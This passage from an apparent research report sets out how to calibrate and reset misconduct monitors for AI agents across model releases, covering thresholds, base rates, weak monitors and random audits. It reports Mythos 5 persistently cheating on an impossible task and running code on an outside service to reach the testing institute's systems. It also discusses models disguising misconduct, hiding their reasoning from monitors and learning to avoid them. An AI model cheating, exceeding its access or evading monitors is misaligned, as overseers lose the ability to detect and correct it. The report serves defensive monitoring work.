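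The remaining policy is to measure honest performance again at each release and rely more on checking the work itself. METR comes close to doing the first part, since it tested both Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1. Regan is doing something similar in chess by retraining his model for the new rating scale. With this policy, a gain in ability doesn't by itself make the subject look guilty. Checking the work also avoids the loss of detection that comes with a new baseline, because a test on new data can expose a saved answer even when the score isn't surprising.

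But measuring a model's ability properly takes time and access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a small number of tests itself, over 10 business days, and called the result preliminary. It was also measuring ability at AI research, whereas a monitor's baseline would need honest scores for every kind of work the model does. And verifying a result may not reveal how the agent got it.

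These policies are compatible because they concern different parts of the rule for setting the threshold. A good record changes the base rate, greater capability changes the harm a miss could do, and a new baseline changes the likelihood ratio. The developer should update the baseline first, because until then a sudden rise in flags could mean that the model has become either more capable or less honest, and changing the threshold wouldn't show which.

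### Monitors weaker than the system they monitor

Developers often use an older or smaller model as the monitor because it is cheaper and they know it better. As the monitored system improves, more of its honest work will look inexplicable to such a monitor, which can't judge from its own experience how well an honest expert would do the task. The system may also get better at making misconduct look ordinary. In the running example, if better disguise lowered the average score of the new model's misconduct from 3.5 to 2.5, a threshold of 4 would catch only 7% of it.

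A weak monitor can still do well if it has extra information, such as a trusted solution to compare the work with, or an easier job, such as looking for specific signs of cheating.

The agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, has been especially useful to weak monitors because a plan to copy the answers is easy to recognize even when the finished code is hard to follow, but this help may not last. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's methods of building models affect two abilities. One is solving problems without writing the reasoning down, which improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase. Both are imperfect measures of how easily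 a monitor can catch a model, but based on them, the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

Using a copy of the new model as the monitor closes the skill gap, but the copy may share the agent's blind spots and could accept the same shortcuts. A developer can use both the copy and a weaker monitor, and have a person examine their disagreements. If the copy can explain a surprising result in a way that the weaker monitor can test, the result is probably honest. Agreement between the monitors is weaker evidence when both are reading the same persuasive explanation.

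### A procedure for a new release

The steps below apply the cost rule to a new model, using the figures from the running example.

1. **Measure honest work.** Run the new model on tasks where it has no opportunity to cheat, and calculate the average and spread of its scores for each kind of work. With 400 independent runs, the average is accurate to about 0.1 standard deviations. An error of that size could raise the false alarms from 135 to about 190. Here the new average is 1.

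2. **Measure misses.** Test the monitor on known misconduct, preferably by the new model. UK AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated its miss rate on examples that people had identified by hand. It still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. Developers should keep the examples used for revising a monitor separate from those used for testing it, or the measured error rates will be too low.

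3. **Include impossible tasks.** An agent can't honestly pass a task that has no solution, so greater ability doesn't shift the baseline there. UK AISI ran such a test by accident when it misconfigured a cybersecurity task. The model tried persistently to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's systems. The developer has to be sure that the task really is impossible, since an able model may find a solution that its designers overlooked.

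4. **Review the costs.** List what the new model will be able to access and who will check its work. In the example, a miss is now ten times as bad as before, or about 126 times as bad as a false alarm.

5. **Set a provisional threshold.** Start from the old model's record, but allow for the chance that the new model is different. With a misconduct rate of 1 in 1,700, the required likelihood ratio is about 13, which corresponds to a score of 3.3. The monitor will catch about 58% of the misconduct and raise about 1,100 false alarms per 100,000 honest tasks. That is tolerable if a flag leads only to a review. Blocking the work or penalizing the model needs a separate, much higher threshold.

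6. **Audit at random and update.** Examine tasks whether or not the monitor flagged them. After 300 clean audits, the estimated rate is about 1 in 7,900 and the threshold rises to 3.9. False alarms fall to about 180, but detection also falls, to 34%. The random audits should therefore continue, because they are one of the few ways to find misconduct with an ordinary score.

7. **Check extraordinary results directly.** If a score lies beyond anything in the honest runs, the baseline is only a guess. Verify the work and read the record of how the agent did it before drawing any conclusion about honesty.

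This procedure starts a new model under closer monitoring than its predecessor's record alone would justify, then relaxes the threshold as evidence about the new model accumulates.

A reset means returning to the provisional threshold and repeating the measurements. New training should trigger a reset, even if the product's name stays the same. Access to new tools or the internet, the removal of a safeguard, or a move to a different kind of work should also trigger one. Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AISI exercise shows how badly a model can behave when several of those conditions differ from everyday use. A change to the monitor, or to what it can read, should trigger a reset too, because the old error rates no longer apply.

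Some triggers come from the results. One confirmed case of serious misconduct is enough, because it contradicts the clean record behind the lower base rate. A sudden change in the number of flags should count too. With an accurate baseline and a false-alarm rate of 135 per 100,000, honest work would produce about 14 flags in 10,000 tasks, and 30 or more less than once in 10,000 such batches. Thirty flags would therefore mean that the baseline was out of date or misconduct had become more common. An unexplained drop should also count, since the model may have learned to avoid the monitor.

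Triggers should be easy to recognize, such as a change in a model's training or permissions. Judgments about capability can come too late, because people can argue for months about whether a model has reached a given level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
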